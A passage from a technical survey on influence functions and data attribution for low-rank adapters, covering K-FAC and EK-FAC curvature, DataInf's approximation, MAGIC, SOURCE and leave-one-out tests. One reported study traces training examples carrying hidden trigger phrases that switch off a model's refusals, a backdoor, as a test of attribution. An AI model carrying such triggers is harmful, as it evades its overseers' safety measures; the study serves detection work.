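For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, $D$ has $r$ rows and $M$ columns, and $U$ has $P$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, from 1 to 32 in the experiments below, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. Papers usually call the two matrices $B$ and $A$, but $A$ already stands for a Kronecker factor here. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, $D$ and $U$ have 32,768 weights each, so the adapter has 65,536, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

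Let $\Gamma=\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$ be the gradient that the full matrix would have. The chain rule gives the adapter's gradients:

$$\nabla_U L=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\Gamma D^\top,\qquad \nabla_D L=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U^\top\Gamma .$$

The gradient of $U$ retains only the input directions of $\Gamma$ spanned by the rows of $D$, and the gradient of $D$ retains only the output directions spanned by the columns of $U$. The rest of $\Gamma$ does not affect the score. An adapter's influence score therefore describes how a training example affects the model when only $U$ and $D$ can change.

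Both matrices are ordinary linear layers with weight sharing, so K-FAC applies to each one. $D$ turns the activation $a_t$ into a vector with $r$ entries, and $U$ turns that vector into the layer's output. The three difficulties below are derived from the formulas, not from measurements of influence scores on trained adapters.

### Directions that change nothing

For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $Q$,

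$$(UQ)(Q^{-1}D)=UD .$$

Replacing $U$ by $UQ$ and $D$ by $Q^{-1}D$ changes the weights but not the model. When $Q$ is close to the identity, this replacement is a small step in weight space, and the curvature along it is zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts $r^2$ redundant parameters per adapter, so a rank-8 adapter has 64 flat directions. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no inverse until damping gives these directions positive eigenvalues.

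Moving along a flat direction changes no output, so neither the query gradient nor any training gradient has a component along it. With the exact matrix, these directions add nothing to the score. Damping creates a problem because it penalises the distance that $U$ and $D$ move. Many combined moves produce the same change in the product, and damping selects the shortest. Which one is shortest depends on how training happened to split the product between the two matrices.

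Consider the smallest possible adapter, with two single weights $u$ and $d$ whose product is 1. Suppose that the query and the training example both have a slope of 1 with respect to the product, and that the curvature with respect to the product is also 1. The gradients of both are $(d,u)$, and the size of the score works out to

$$\frac{u^2+d^2}{u^2+d^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the score is 0.67 for $u=d=1$ and 0.94 for $u=4$, $d=1/4$, although the two models are identical. Both scores approach 1 as the damping approaches zero. The plain gradient dot product is 2 in the first case and 16.06 in the second, so it depends much more strongly on how the product $ud$ is divided between $u$ and $d$.

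*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that equivalent factor pairs have the same loss but can have different Hessians. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rewrote six trained adapters in equivalent coordinates (three of rank 16 on DistilBERT and three of rank 8 on RoBERTa). The predictions stayed the same, but the rewriting could change which training examples had gradients above a clipping threshold and which of the $r$ components ranked as most important. Kim did not compute influence scores, but a score without curvature uses the same raw gradients.

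The damping rule of Grosse and colleagues removes part of this dependence. If each matrix has its own block and $\lambda$ is proportional to the block's average eigenvalue, multiplying $U$ by a constant and dividing $D$ by it doesn't change the score. Using a different constant for one of the $r$ components than for the others still changes it.

### Two matrices that act as one

Giving $U$ and $D$ separate curvature blocks treats them as unrelated, although they can change the full matrix in some of the same ways. A change in $U$ moves the full matrix by $\delta U\,D$ and a change in $D$ moves it by $U\,\delta D$, so either one can produce any change of the form $UXD$, where $X$ is an $r\times r$ matrix. Separate blocks count such a change twice, as they do for the gate and up-projection of a gated MLP.

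In the rank-8 example, the overlap has 64 dimensions out of about 65,000. If the frozen layer's curvature had K-FAC's Kronecker form, the entire coupling between $U$ and $D$ would also involve at most 64 directions on each side. This suggests a modest error. But the overlap could matter more than its size implies, because training fits $U$ and $D$ to the same gradients, and a large part of each new gradient may lie in the overlap.

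The curvature block for one matrix also depends on the current value of the other. *OP-LoRA* (2024) derives the curvature of $U$ by applying $D$ to both sides of the full matrix's curvature. Holding $D$ fixed is valid for an infinitesimal step, but it adds another source of error when the step is as large as one from deleting a group of examples.

One could treat each weight matrix's adapter as a single block. At rank 8, each block has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. This is feasible for a few small adapters but impractical for a large model with hundreds.

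### Why EK-FAC saves so little storage

K-FAC's factors for the adapter follow from the factors $A$ and $S$ of the frozen layer:

| Matrix | Input factor | Output factor |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $A$ | $(\alpha/r)^2\,U^\top SU$ |
| $U$ | $DAD^\top$ | $(\alpha/r)^2\,S$ |

Each thin matrix has one tiny factor, 8 by 8, and one that is as large as the frozen layer's. EK-FAC's storage formula, $M/P+P/M+1$, makes the consequence plain. For an 8 by 4,096 matrix it gives

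$$\frac{4096}{8}+\frac{8}{4096}+1\approx 513$$

times the parameter count, compared with 3 for a square layer. The table compares the whole adapter with the layer it modifies.

| | Full square layer | Rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | 16.8 million | 65,536 |
| Numbers in one example's gradient | 16.8 million | 65,536 |
| Numbers that EK-FAC stores | 50.3 million | 33.6 million |
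| Eigendecompositions of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices | 2 | 2 |

The adapter makes each gradient 256 times smaller, but it reduces the storage needed for the curvature by only a third, and the eigendecompositions take about as long as before. An adapter therefore helps most where the training gradients are the bottleneck, and much less with fitting the curvature.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies K-FAC to adapters on Llama 2 7B to estimate the model's uncertainty. Storing the large K-FAC factors in full would have cancelled the memory savings from using adapters, so the method builds a low-rank version of each one incrementally, without forming the full factor. The same approach should work for influence functions, but it would treat the discarded directions as if they had no curvature.

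K-FAC can also be used to train adapters. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes an optimiser that builds its Kronecker factors from the adapter's internal activations and gradients, which are 8-entry vectors in this example. These factors are small, but they describe curvature only within the subspace that the adapter already occupies.

### DataInf and the swapped average

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoided Kronecker factors altogether. Their starting point is one damped block per layer, built from the gradients $h_i$ of the $n$ training examples. The method then swaps the order of two operations. Instead of averaging the examples' matrices and inverting the result, it inverts each example's matrix and averages the inverses:

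$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_ih_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_ih_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

The matrices on the right are easy to invert, because each one is a single outer product plus a multiple of the identity. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for such matrices, turns the right-hand side into

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_ih_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert h_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

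Multiplying this by a query gradient takes only dot products, so the method needs no matrix inversion, eigendecomposition or iteration. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of weights. The gradients use the dataset's labels, so the matrix is the empirical Fisher, but the identity that Kwon and colleagues cite to justify it averages over labels drawn from the model.

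The swap is not exact. Take one weight, two examples with squared gradients of 1 and 9, and damping of 1. The correct inverse is

$$\frac{1}{(1+9)/2+1}=\frac16\approx0.167,$$

while DataInf gives

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{1}{1+1}+\frac{1}{9+1}\Big)=0.30 .$$

DataInf's answer is 80% too large. The error is always in this direction, because inverting several terms and then averaging them never gives a smaller result than averaging them first and then inverting. With damping of 0.1 instead of 1, the exact answer is 0.196 and DataInf's is 0.51.

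The swap has a more serious effect when there are many weights. Suppose that a matrix has 32,768 weights and all the gradients have the same squared length $s$. The damping rule that Kwon and colleagues use then sets $\lambda$ to $0.1s/32{,}768$. Consider a very steep direction, an eigenvector that accounts for a tenth of the squared gradient length on average. The exact inverse makes its multiplier over 30,000 times smaller than that of a flat direction, while DataInf makes it only 10% smaller. DataInf can greatly shrink a direction's multiplier only if nearly every training gradient points along that direction. Otherwise, its result stays close to the plain gradient dot product.

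### DataInf's error bound and results

Kwon and colleagues prove that the error of the swapped inverse grows at most in proportion to $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights in the layer. They conclude that the method suits adapters particularly well, because adapters have a small $d$. The bound assumes bounded gradient entries, and its proof divides by $\lambda^3$, so the damping $\lambda$ must also stay away from zero. But a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Every eigenvalue of either inverse lies between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so their difference cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, whatever $d$ is. The theorem is correct but is little reason to expect better accuracy at low rank, which makes the experiments more important.

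In the first experiment, the team flipped 20% of the labels in four short-text classification tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million weights) on them. They put adapters on the attention value matrices and compared each method with the exact inverse of the same damped blocks. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the correlations at rank 1 were 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf stayed ahead at ranks 2 and 4, and its correlation generally fell as the rank rose, as the team expected from the theorem.

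LiSSA ran for only 10 iterations, though accurate results often take thousands. The exact calculation still uses the empirical Fisher and ignores curvature between layers. The correlation with that reference is 0.64 at the lowest possible rank, so the swap alone causes substantial error.

DataInf's clearest advantage was speed. It took 13 seconds to score 4,500 examples from a question-matching dataset, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact inverse took 11,279. At rank 4, DataInf detected the flipped labels about as well as the exact method, and sometimes better, so evidently bad labels can be found without accurate influence scores. The pattern was similar at ranks 1, 2 and 8, although the exact calculation at rank 8 exceeded the 12-hour limit.

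The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on three artificial datasets, each with ten classes and 90 training examples per class. They tested whether the training examples most helpful to a query came from the query's class. The table gives the share of the top 90 examples that did.

| Dataset | Gradient dot product | DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Arithmetic word problems, answer only | 25.8% | 99.9% |
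| Arithmetic word problems, with reasoning | 25.8% | 99.6% |

The improvement on arithmetic is large, perhaps because the arithmetic examples' gradients shared one dominant direction, the only case in which DataInf makes a strong correction. The paper does not test this explanation. The examples within a class follow the same template, so a method can pass the evaluation without distinguishing between individual documents in a class.

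For small fine-tuning sets, there is also a way to avoid the swap. Let $X$ be the table whose $n$ rows are the training gradients. A standard identity gives the exact inverse-Hessian-vector product for the same matrix:

$$\Big(\frac1nX^\top X+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}v=\frac1\lambda\Big[v-X^\top\big(n\lambda I+XX^\top\big)^{-1}Xv\Big].$$

The only matrix to invert has $n$ rows and columns. With 900 examples, that means 810,000 entries, however many weights the adapter has.

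An alternative is to use an iterative solver, which needs neither Kronecker factors nor the swap. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B with rank-8 adapters on all four attention projections, then iteratively solves the damped linear system for the roughly 1.2 million adapter weights.

### A systematic negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on adapters. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B using rank-4 adapters on the attention query and value matrices, and compared DataInf, LiSSA with 10 iterations and the gradient dot product.

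The baseline, representation similarity, uses no gradients. It takes the model's final-layer vector at the last token of each text and finds training examples whose vectors are similar to the query's.

The study had three tasks. In the first, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples and varying numbers of benign ones, and the method had to trace a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. In the second, it had to match a query to training examples of the same class, in datasets of emotions, sentence transformations and arithmetic problems. In the third, the training examples contained hidden trigger phrases that switch off the model's refusals, and the method had to find examples with the same trigger as the query. The table shows the percentage of the time that the top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

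| Task | Llama: dot product | Llama: DataInf | Llama: representations | Mistral: dot product | Mistral: DataInf | Mistral: representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 benign | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 20 harmful, 60 benign | 29.2 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 7.5 | 98.3 |
| 20 harmful, 230 benign | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 35.5 | 92.2 |
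| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 100 |
| 1 trigger | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 79.0 | 100 |
| 3 triggers | 32.7 | 52.0 | 100 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 100 |
| 5 triggers | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 95.7 |

LiSSA's results were mostly within a percentage point of the dot product's. The failure on harmful data is hard to dismiss, because the 20 harmful examples clearly changed the model's behavior. Fine-tuning Llama on the mixed data raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on benign data alone raised it only to 0.48%.

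Representation similarity looks weaker beyond the top-ranked example. With 230 benign examples, 16.1% of its top 20 examples for Mistral were harmful, compared with 10 to 11% for the gradient methods. For Llama, the figures were 51.3% and 13 to 14%.

The team also fine-tuned new models on the examples selected with each method. On emotions and sentence transformations, selecting by representation similarity produced more accurate models. On arithmetic, the examples from every method worked about as well as the full dataset. This experiment tests which method is better for selecting training data for a task, which is related to measuring how one example changed an existing model but is not the same.

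The new study took its sentence transformations and arithmetic problems from Kwon and colleagues, so the two studies can be compared. On sentence transformations, 99.7% of DataInf's top results were same-class examples in the original study and 24.4% were in the new one, by almost the same measure. On arithmetic with reasoning, the dot product's score rose from 25.8% to 85.1%. The studies differed in model size, rank and number of training passes. Kwon and colleagues had also added a chatbot name to each prompt, with a different name for each type of transformation, which may have made the classes easier to match. We can't conclude much about adapters in general from either study's scores, because they differ so much in both directions.

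### The proposed causes

Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is error in the inverse-Hessian-vector product. They argue that an adapter's Hessian has low rank, so even light damping makes the inverse almost a multiple of the identity, and the influence function reduces to a gradient dot product.

Low rank alone does not justify the approximation. The derivation expands the inverse as a series that converges only if the largest eigenvalue is smaller than the damping $\lambda$. If a matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100 and the damping is 0.1, the correct multiplier in that direction is 0.01, but the approximation gives 10. The paper uses the damping rule of Grosse and colleagues, which sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, and under this rule low rank makes the approximation worse. For an adapter matrix with 16,384 weights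 and 900 training examples, the empirical Fisher matrix has rank at most 900, so its nonzero eigenvalues average at least 182 times the damping.

So the correct inverse would differ greatly from the identity. DataInf more likely resembles the dot product because it averages inverses instead of inverting the average, and LiSSA because it stops after 10 iterations. If so, the experiments show that poor curvature estimates add little, but they don't show how much a good one would add.

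Their second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. They scored examples with checkpoints saved throughout training. Representation similarity stayed accurate, while DataInf and the dot product gave unstable results that rose and fell together. This is a problem in practice because the score depends on when training stops. The proximal Bregman response function makes the formula meaningful for an unconverged model, but it does not guarantee that scores will agree between checkpoints.

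The last explanation concerns the definition itself, because a change in the weights need not reflect a change in behaviour. When the team compared versions of Llama, they found that fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data each moved the weights by a distance of 0.13. Yet the harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 91 percentage points, and the benign data raised it by only 0.24. Two other models had almost the same success rate even though their weights differed by 0.16.

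These measurements are a good argument against ranking examples by how far they move the weights. They do not refute the definition of influence, because an influence function takes the dot product of the movement with the query gradient, so two steps of equal length can have very different effects on the query. A more troublesome objection is that a linear estimate may fail when fine-tuning moves a model from refusing almost every harmful request to answering almost every one.

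### Do the negative results reach EK-FAC?

Li, Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence against DataInf, short runs of LiSSA and gradient dot products. They did not test K-FAC or EK-FAC, so their results cannot show how much a better curvature estimate would help. The problem of choosing a checkpoint also applies to EK-FAC, and the objection to the definition would too if it were correct.

Which method performs better also depends on whether the examples are judged by their relevance to the query or by their effect on the model. Li and colleagues, the separate team that developed LoRIF, compared representation similarity with gradient methods on OLMo 3 7B. A language model rated the examples chosen by representation similarity as more relevant to the query than those chosen by LoGra. But when the team trained the model for one more step on the selected examples, those chosen by the gradient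 methods raised the probability of the query's text more.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, did include EK-FAC. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe refusals to toxic prompts, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The other task was to find the training sentences behind a fact, after the team had swapped names in the data to break the word overlap between query and evidence. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B. The first two columns show the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the third shows the mean reciprocal rank.

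| Method | Unsafe data | Unsafe data with safe lookalikes | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.758 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.839 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.881 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.785 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.786 |

EK-FAC beat DataInf and the dot product on all three, so using curvature helped on this model. DataInf was almost identical to the dot product, as the analysis of its swapped average predicts. Representation similarity still did best at finding unsafe data, but it came last on facts. On Pythia 1B, EK-FAC's advantage mostly disappeared. EK-FAC scored 0.571 on unsafe data and 0.313 with the lookalikes, against 0.563 and 0.328 for DataInf, and the two tied on facts.

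Comparing gradients by cosine similarity improved the detection of unsafe data more than EK-FAC's curvature did. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared unnormalised gradient scores with representations, so some of the gap they found may come from a few examples whose gradients have very large norms. The benchmark compares scoring methods rather than forms of tuning, so its results cannot determine how well EK-FAC handles an adapter's two coupled matrices.

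### An adapter experiment that checked by retraining

Quirke and colleagues used their library, Bergson, to show that attribution through adapters can identify influential training data. They started from Deep Ignorance 7B, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. Using rank-32 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, they fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of biosecurity-related text. Then they scored every training token by its effect on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge.

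To check the scores, the researchers removed the 10% of tokens ranked most influential and retrained. Test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

This is stronger evidence than matching classes, because it measures what happens when the data are missing. It also weakens the argument that adapter weights are too loosely tied to behaviour for attribution to work. But the scores came from MAGIC, which backpropagates through the entire training run, rather than from an influence function. MAGIC needs no inverse curvature matrix, so the experiment avoids the problems caused by damping and by treating blocks separately. It shows that the information needed for attribution is available when only an adapter is trained, but not how much of it EK-FAC would recover. The query was also an average over many test questions, which is an easier target than a single answer.

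### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to pretraining

Even a perfect adapter score covers only the fine-tuning data, because the adapter's training loss is a sum over fine-tuning examples. Pretraining documents shaped $W_0$, which the calculation holds fixed. One can still put a pretraining document's gradient with respect to $U$ and $D$ into the formula, but the result estimates the effect of adding that document to the fine-tuning set, not the effect it had during pretraining.

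Adapter scores can mislead a user. If a model answers a question from knowledge it acquired in pretraining, the scores will still rank some fine-tuning example first, perhaps one that taught only the format of the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, address the problem for models in which fine-tuning updates all the weights. They extend earlier work by Hongge Chen and colleagues, who had considered a frozen text encoder with a new classifier on top. The idea is to follow a pretraining document's effect through both stages. Let $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$ be the pretrained weights and $\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}$ the fine-tuned ones. Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning behaves as if it minimised

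$$L_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}\rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights near their starting point. At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel. Differentiating that condition shows how the fine-tuned weights follow a small shift in the pretrained ones:

$$d\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}=\mu\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\mu I)^{-1}\,d\theta^{\mathrm{pt}} .$$

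In a direction where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply, the fine-tuning data determine the weights and the shift mostly disappears. In a flat direction it passes through almost unchanged. Combining this with the usual formula for the pretraining stage gives, apart from the sign and the constant $\mu$, which do not vary between documents,

$$\nabla f(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\mu I)^{-1}\,H_{\mathrm{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{pt}}(z,\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}) .$$

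The score now has two inverse curvature matrices, one per stage. Bao and colleagues approximate both with damped EK-FAC over the attention and MLP matrices. They compute the pretraining gradient at the pretrained weights, so the method still works if fine-tuning replaces the output layer.

Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so the team checked whether the weights stay close to their starting point anyway. In two pairs of public models, fine-tuning moved them by no more than 8% of their original length. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because weights can stay close without minimising the penalised loss.

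To test the scores, the team asked BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, questions about facts and searched for the sentences that state those facts. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage score beat word matching, representation similarity, gradient dot products and an EK-FAC score computed from the fine-tuned model alone. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the three gradient-based scores differed little. Even the best method was far from reliable, and the test counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it.

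Bao and colleagues did not apply their method to adapters, but the same reasoning can be extended, again as a derivation. Let $\phi$ be the adapter's weights and $\theta$ the frozen ones. A pretraining document that shifts $\theta$ changes the output directly, and also changes which adapter fits the fine-tuning data best. If fine-tuning ends at a minimum for $\phi$, the influence is

$$-\big(\nabla_\theta f-H_{\theta\phi}H_{\phi\phi}^{-1}\nabla_\phi f\big)^\top H_{\mathrm{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{pt}}(z),$$

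where $H_{\phi\phi}$ is the fine-tuning curvature of the adapter, which needs damping because of its flat directions, and $H_{\theta\phi}$ is the curvature that the adapter shares with the frozen weights. This version needs no assumption about a penalty, because the frozen weights do not move during fine-tuning. The simplest estimate drops the second term and treats the adapter as if it would have come out the same whatever the pretraining data. Either way, the calculation requires gradients and curvature for all the frozen weights, so tracing an answer back to pretraining gives up the savings that made the adapter attractive.

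## How well do the scores predict what retraining does?

Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the small adjustment to a finished model that influence functions approximate. They did not check them by retraining, which they thought would take too much computation and was a poor match for what the formula estimates. Later teams did retrain, mostly with small models, and found much weaker agreement.

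### Agreement with the PBRF

The 2023 tests covered small perceptrons, a ResNet-20 that classifies photographs, and a language model with 810 million weights. For each network, the team correlated the scores of 500 randomly chosen training examples with the changes the PBRF gives. They could minimise the PBRF objective to convergence on the small networks, but on the language model they ran many optimiser steps for five queries and treated the result as an approximation.

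EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, the iterative solver, and both beat the plain gradient dot product on every task. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries. On the language model, the sequences EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

This was a good reason to prefer EK-FAC to LiSSA, but it is weak evidence that the scores predict what retraining does. Bae and colleagues had shown that influence scores can match the PBRF closely and still fail to predict the results of retraining.

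The random sample is a further limitation. Grosse and colleagues found that the largest scores follow a power law. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. People use influence functions to find these rare sequences, but a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including an example as rare as one in 10,000. The team also didn't repeat the check on its 52-billion-parameter model.

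The effect of a single training sequence is also small. A score of 1 means one extra copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of eight queries. Most retraining tests therefore either remove many examples at once or hold the randomness in training fixed.

### Four methods and 400 retrained models

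Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times to measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They used 50 test passages as queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.257 | 0.295 |
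| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the order is not due to which models the team happened to retrain. As a rough comparison, the squared Pearson correlations imply that MAGIC accounts for about 96% of the variation in the retrained models' outputs and EK-FAC for about 9%.

LDS values can be compared only within one experiment. In the LoRIF paper's GPT-2 test, which used a larger training set, EK-FAC scored higher but still far below 1.

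### How MAGIC and SOURCE follow a training run

MAGIC, a method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, treats the whole training run as one long calculation. Every example gets a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and MAGIC computes how the query's output at the end depends on each weight. With plain gradient descent, step $t$ of training is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t),$$

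where $B_t$ is the batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. MAGIC starts from the query gradient at the final weights, $\delta_T=\nabla f(\theta_T)$, and works backward through the steps:

$$\delta_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_{t+1}.$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of that batch's summed loss. An example in batch $t$ gets the score $-\eta\,\delta_{t+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, and an example that appears in several batches gets the sum of its scores from those batches.

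No step requires an inverse. MAGIC multiplies by $H_t$ by taking derivatives through the real network, so it needs neither separate blocks for each layer nor Kronecker factors. However, it needs the model's state at every step, while EK-FAC needs only the last one. Quirke and colleagues reduce the storage by saving some states and recomputing the others. In one of their schedules, the number of stored states grows with the square root of the number of steps, to roughly 100 for a run of 10,000 steps, and computation stays proportional to the length of the run. Each new query still requires another backward pass through training. Developers of many open models publish only the final weights, so outsiders can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning runs of those models.

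SOURCE is a compromise. Within each of its few training segments, it treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an example that contributes at each of $K$ steps then has a total effect proportional to

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}.$$

SOURCE therefore needs a few checkpoints and a curvature approximation for each. With one segment and infinitely many steps, the multiplier becomes $1/\sigma$, as in the ordinary influence function.

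This formula helps explain what an influence function loses by using only the final checkpoint. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, both multipliers are 0.1 in a steep direction with curvature 10. In a flat direction with curvature 0.01, the multiplier is 9.5 for the training run and 100 for the undamped influence function. Damping can correct this. Adding 0.1 to the curvature lowers the influence function's multiplier to 9.1.

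Damping cannot account for when an example appeared in training. If an example appears in only one batch, its effect along a direction is multiplied by $1-\eta\sigma$ at every later step. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the effect remains in the steep direction, compared with 99% in the flat direction. Yet two documents with the same gradient at the final weights get the same EK-FAC score, even if one appeared 100 steps before the end and the other in the last batch. This matters for language models because pretraining often uses each document only once.

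MAGIC's near-perfect score is also possible only if the retrained runs differ in little besides the missing data, because changing the order of examples would add variation that no attribution score could predict. MAGIC therefore explains one particular run very well, but its scores may not predict the average over many random orders equally well.

### Why the optimiser matters

The backward formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient ($m$) and squared gradient ($v$). AdamW corrects both averages for starting at zero, then moves each weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt v$, with a small constant added to the denominator. Removing an example therefore changes later steps through $m$ and $v$ as well as through the weights.

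Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured what happens when an attribution method ignores this. They removed a training example from its batch and replayed the rest of the run unchanged. The correlations below compare the predicted and actual changes in loss. SGD-influence unrolls the run as if it had used gradient descent. AdamW-influence, the team's new method, removes the example's gradient and follows the resulting change through the weights, $m$ and $v$.

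| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

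Matching the optimiser helped in every setting and nearly doubled the correlation on GPT-2, but AdamW-influence was still poor at the higher learning rates. Deng and colleagues divide the total error into mismatch with the real training procedure, error from approximating a curved response with a straight line, and numerical noise. On the digit perceptron, the straight-line approximation caused most of the error that remained after they matched the optimiser.

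That error grows with the learning rate, because each step moves the weights further from where the derivative is accurate. It also accumulates over the steps that follow the removed example. For examples near the end of a run, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digit networks. The team also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining. On the digit networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could use it to identify which scores to distrust.

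EK-FAC doesn't model the optimiser, which affects the final parameters when training stops before reaching a minimum. A more accurate curvature matrix at the last checkpoint can't correct for this, because it doesn't show the path the parameters took during training. The omission wouldn't matter at a true minimum, which is in the same place whichever optimiser finds it.

### Leave-one-out tests up to 7 billion weights

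Liu and colleagues used the same kind of replay to compare more methods on larger models. They continued pretraining GPT-2, Qwen2.5 1.5B and OLMo 3 7B on 512 WikiText-2 sequences of 128 tokens each, which took 16 AdamW steps. Then they replayed the run 50 times, leaving out one randomly chosen sequence each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out sequences. The table gives the average rank correlation for each model and the time to score all 64 queries on GPT-2. Every method ran on one B200, a data-centre GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory.

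| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 3 7B | Time on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory | 1,137 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory | 1,265 s |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | out of disk space | 846 s |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 28 s |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 15 s |
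| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 17 s |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 34 s |

EK-FAC looks much better here than in the LDS test, but this task is easier because the run is very short, the learning rate is low, and only one sequence changes. Even so, full EK-FAC fell from 0.66 on GPT-2 to 0.40 on the 7-billion-parameter model. This decline may not be a general trend, since each model had only one training run and the models differ in more than size.

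The most promising result for larger models comes from the sampled version of AdamW-influence, which averages the scores from ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer. On OLMo, it was more accurate than full EK-FAC and about 20 times faster. SOURCE did surprisingly badly on Qwen, where it took nearly eight hours and scored below EK-FAC, so using more checkpoints doesn't guarantee better scores.

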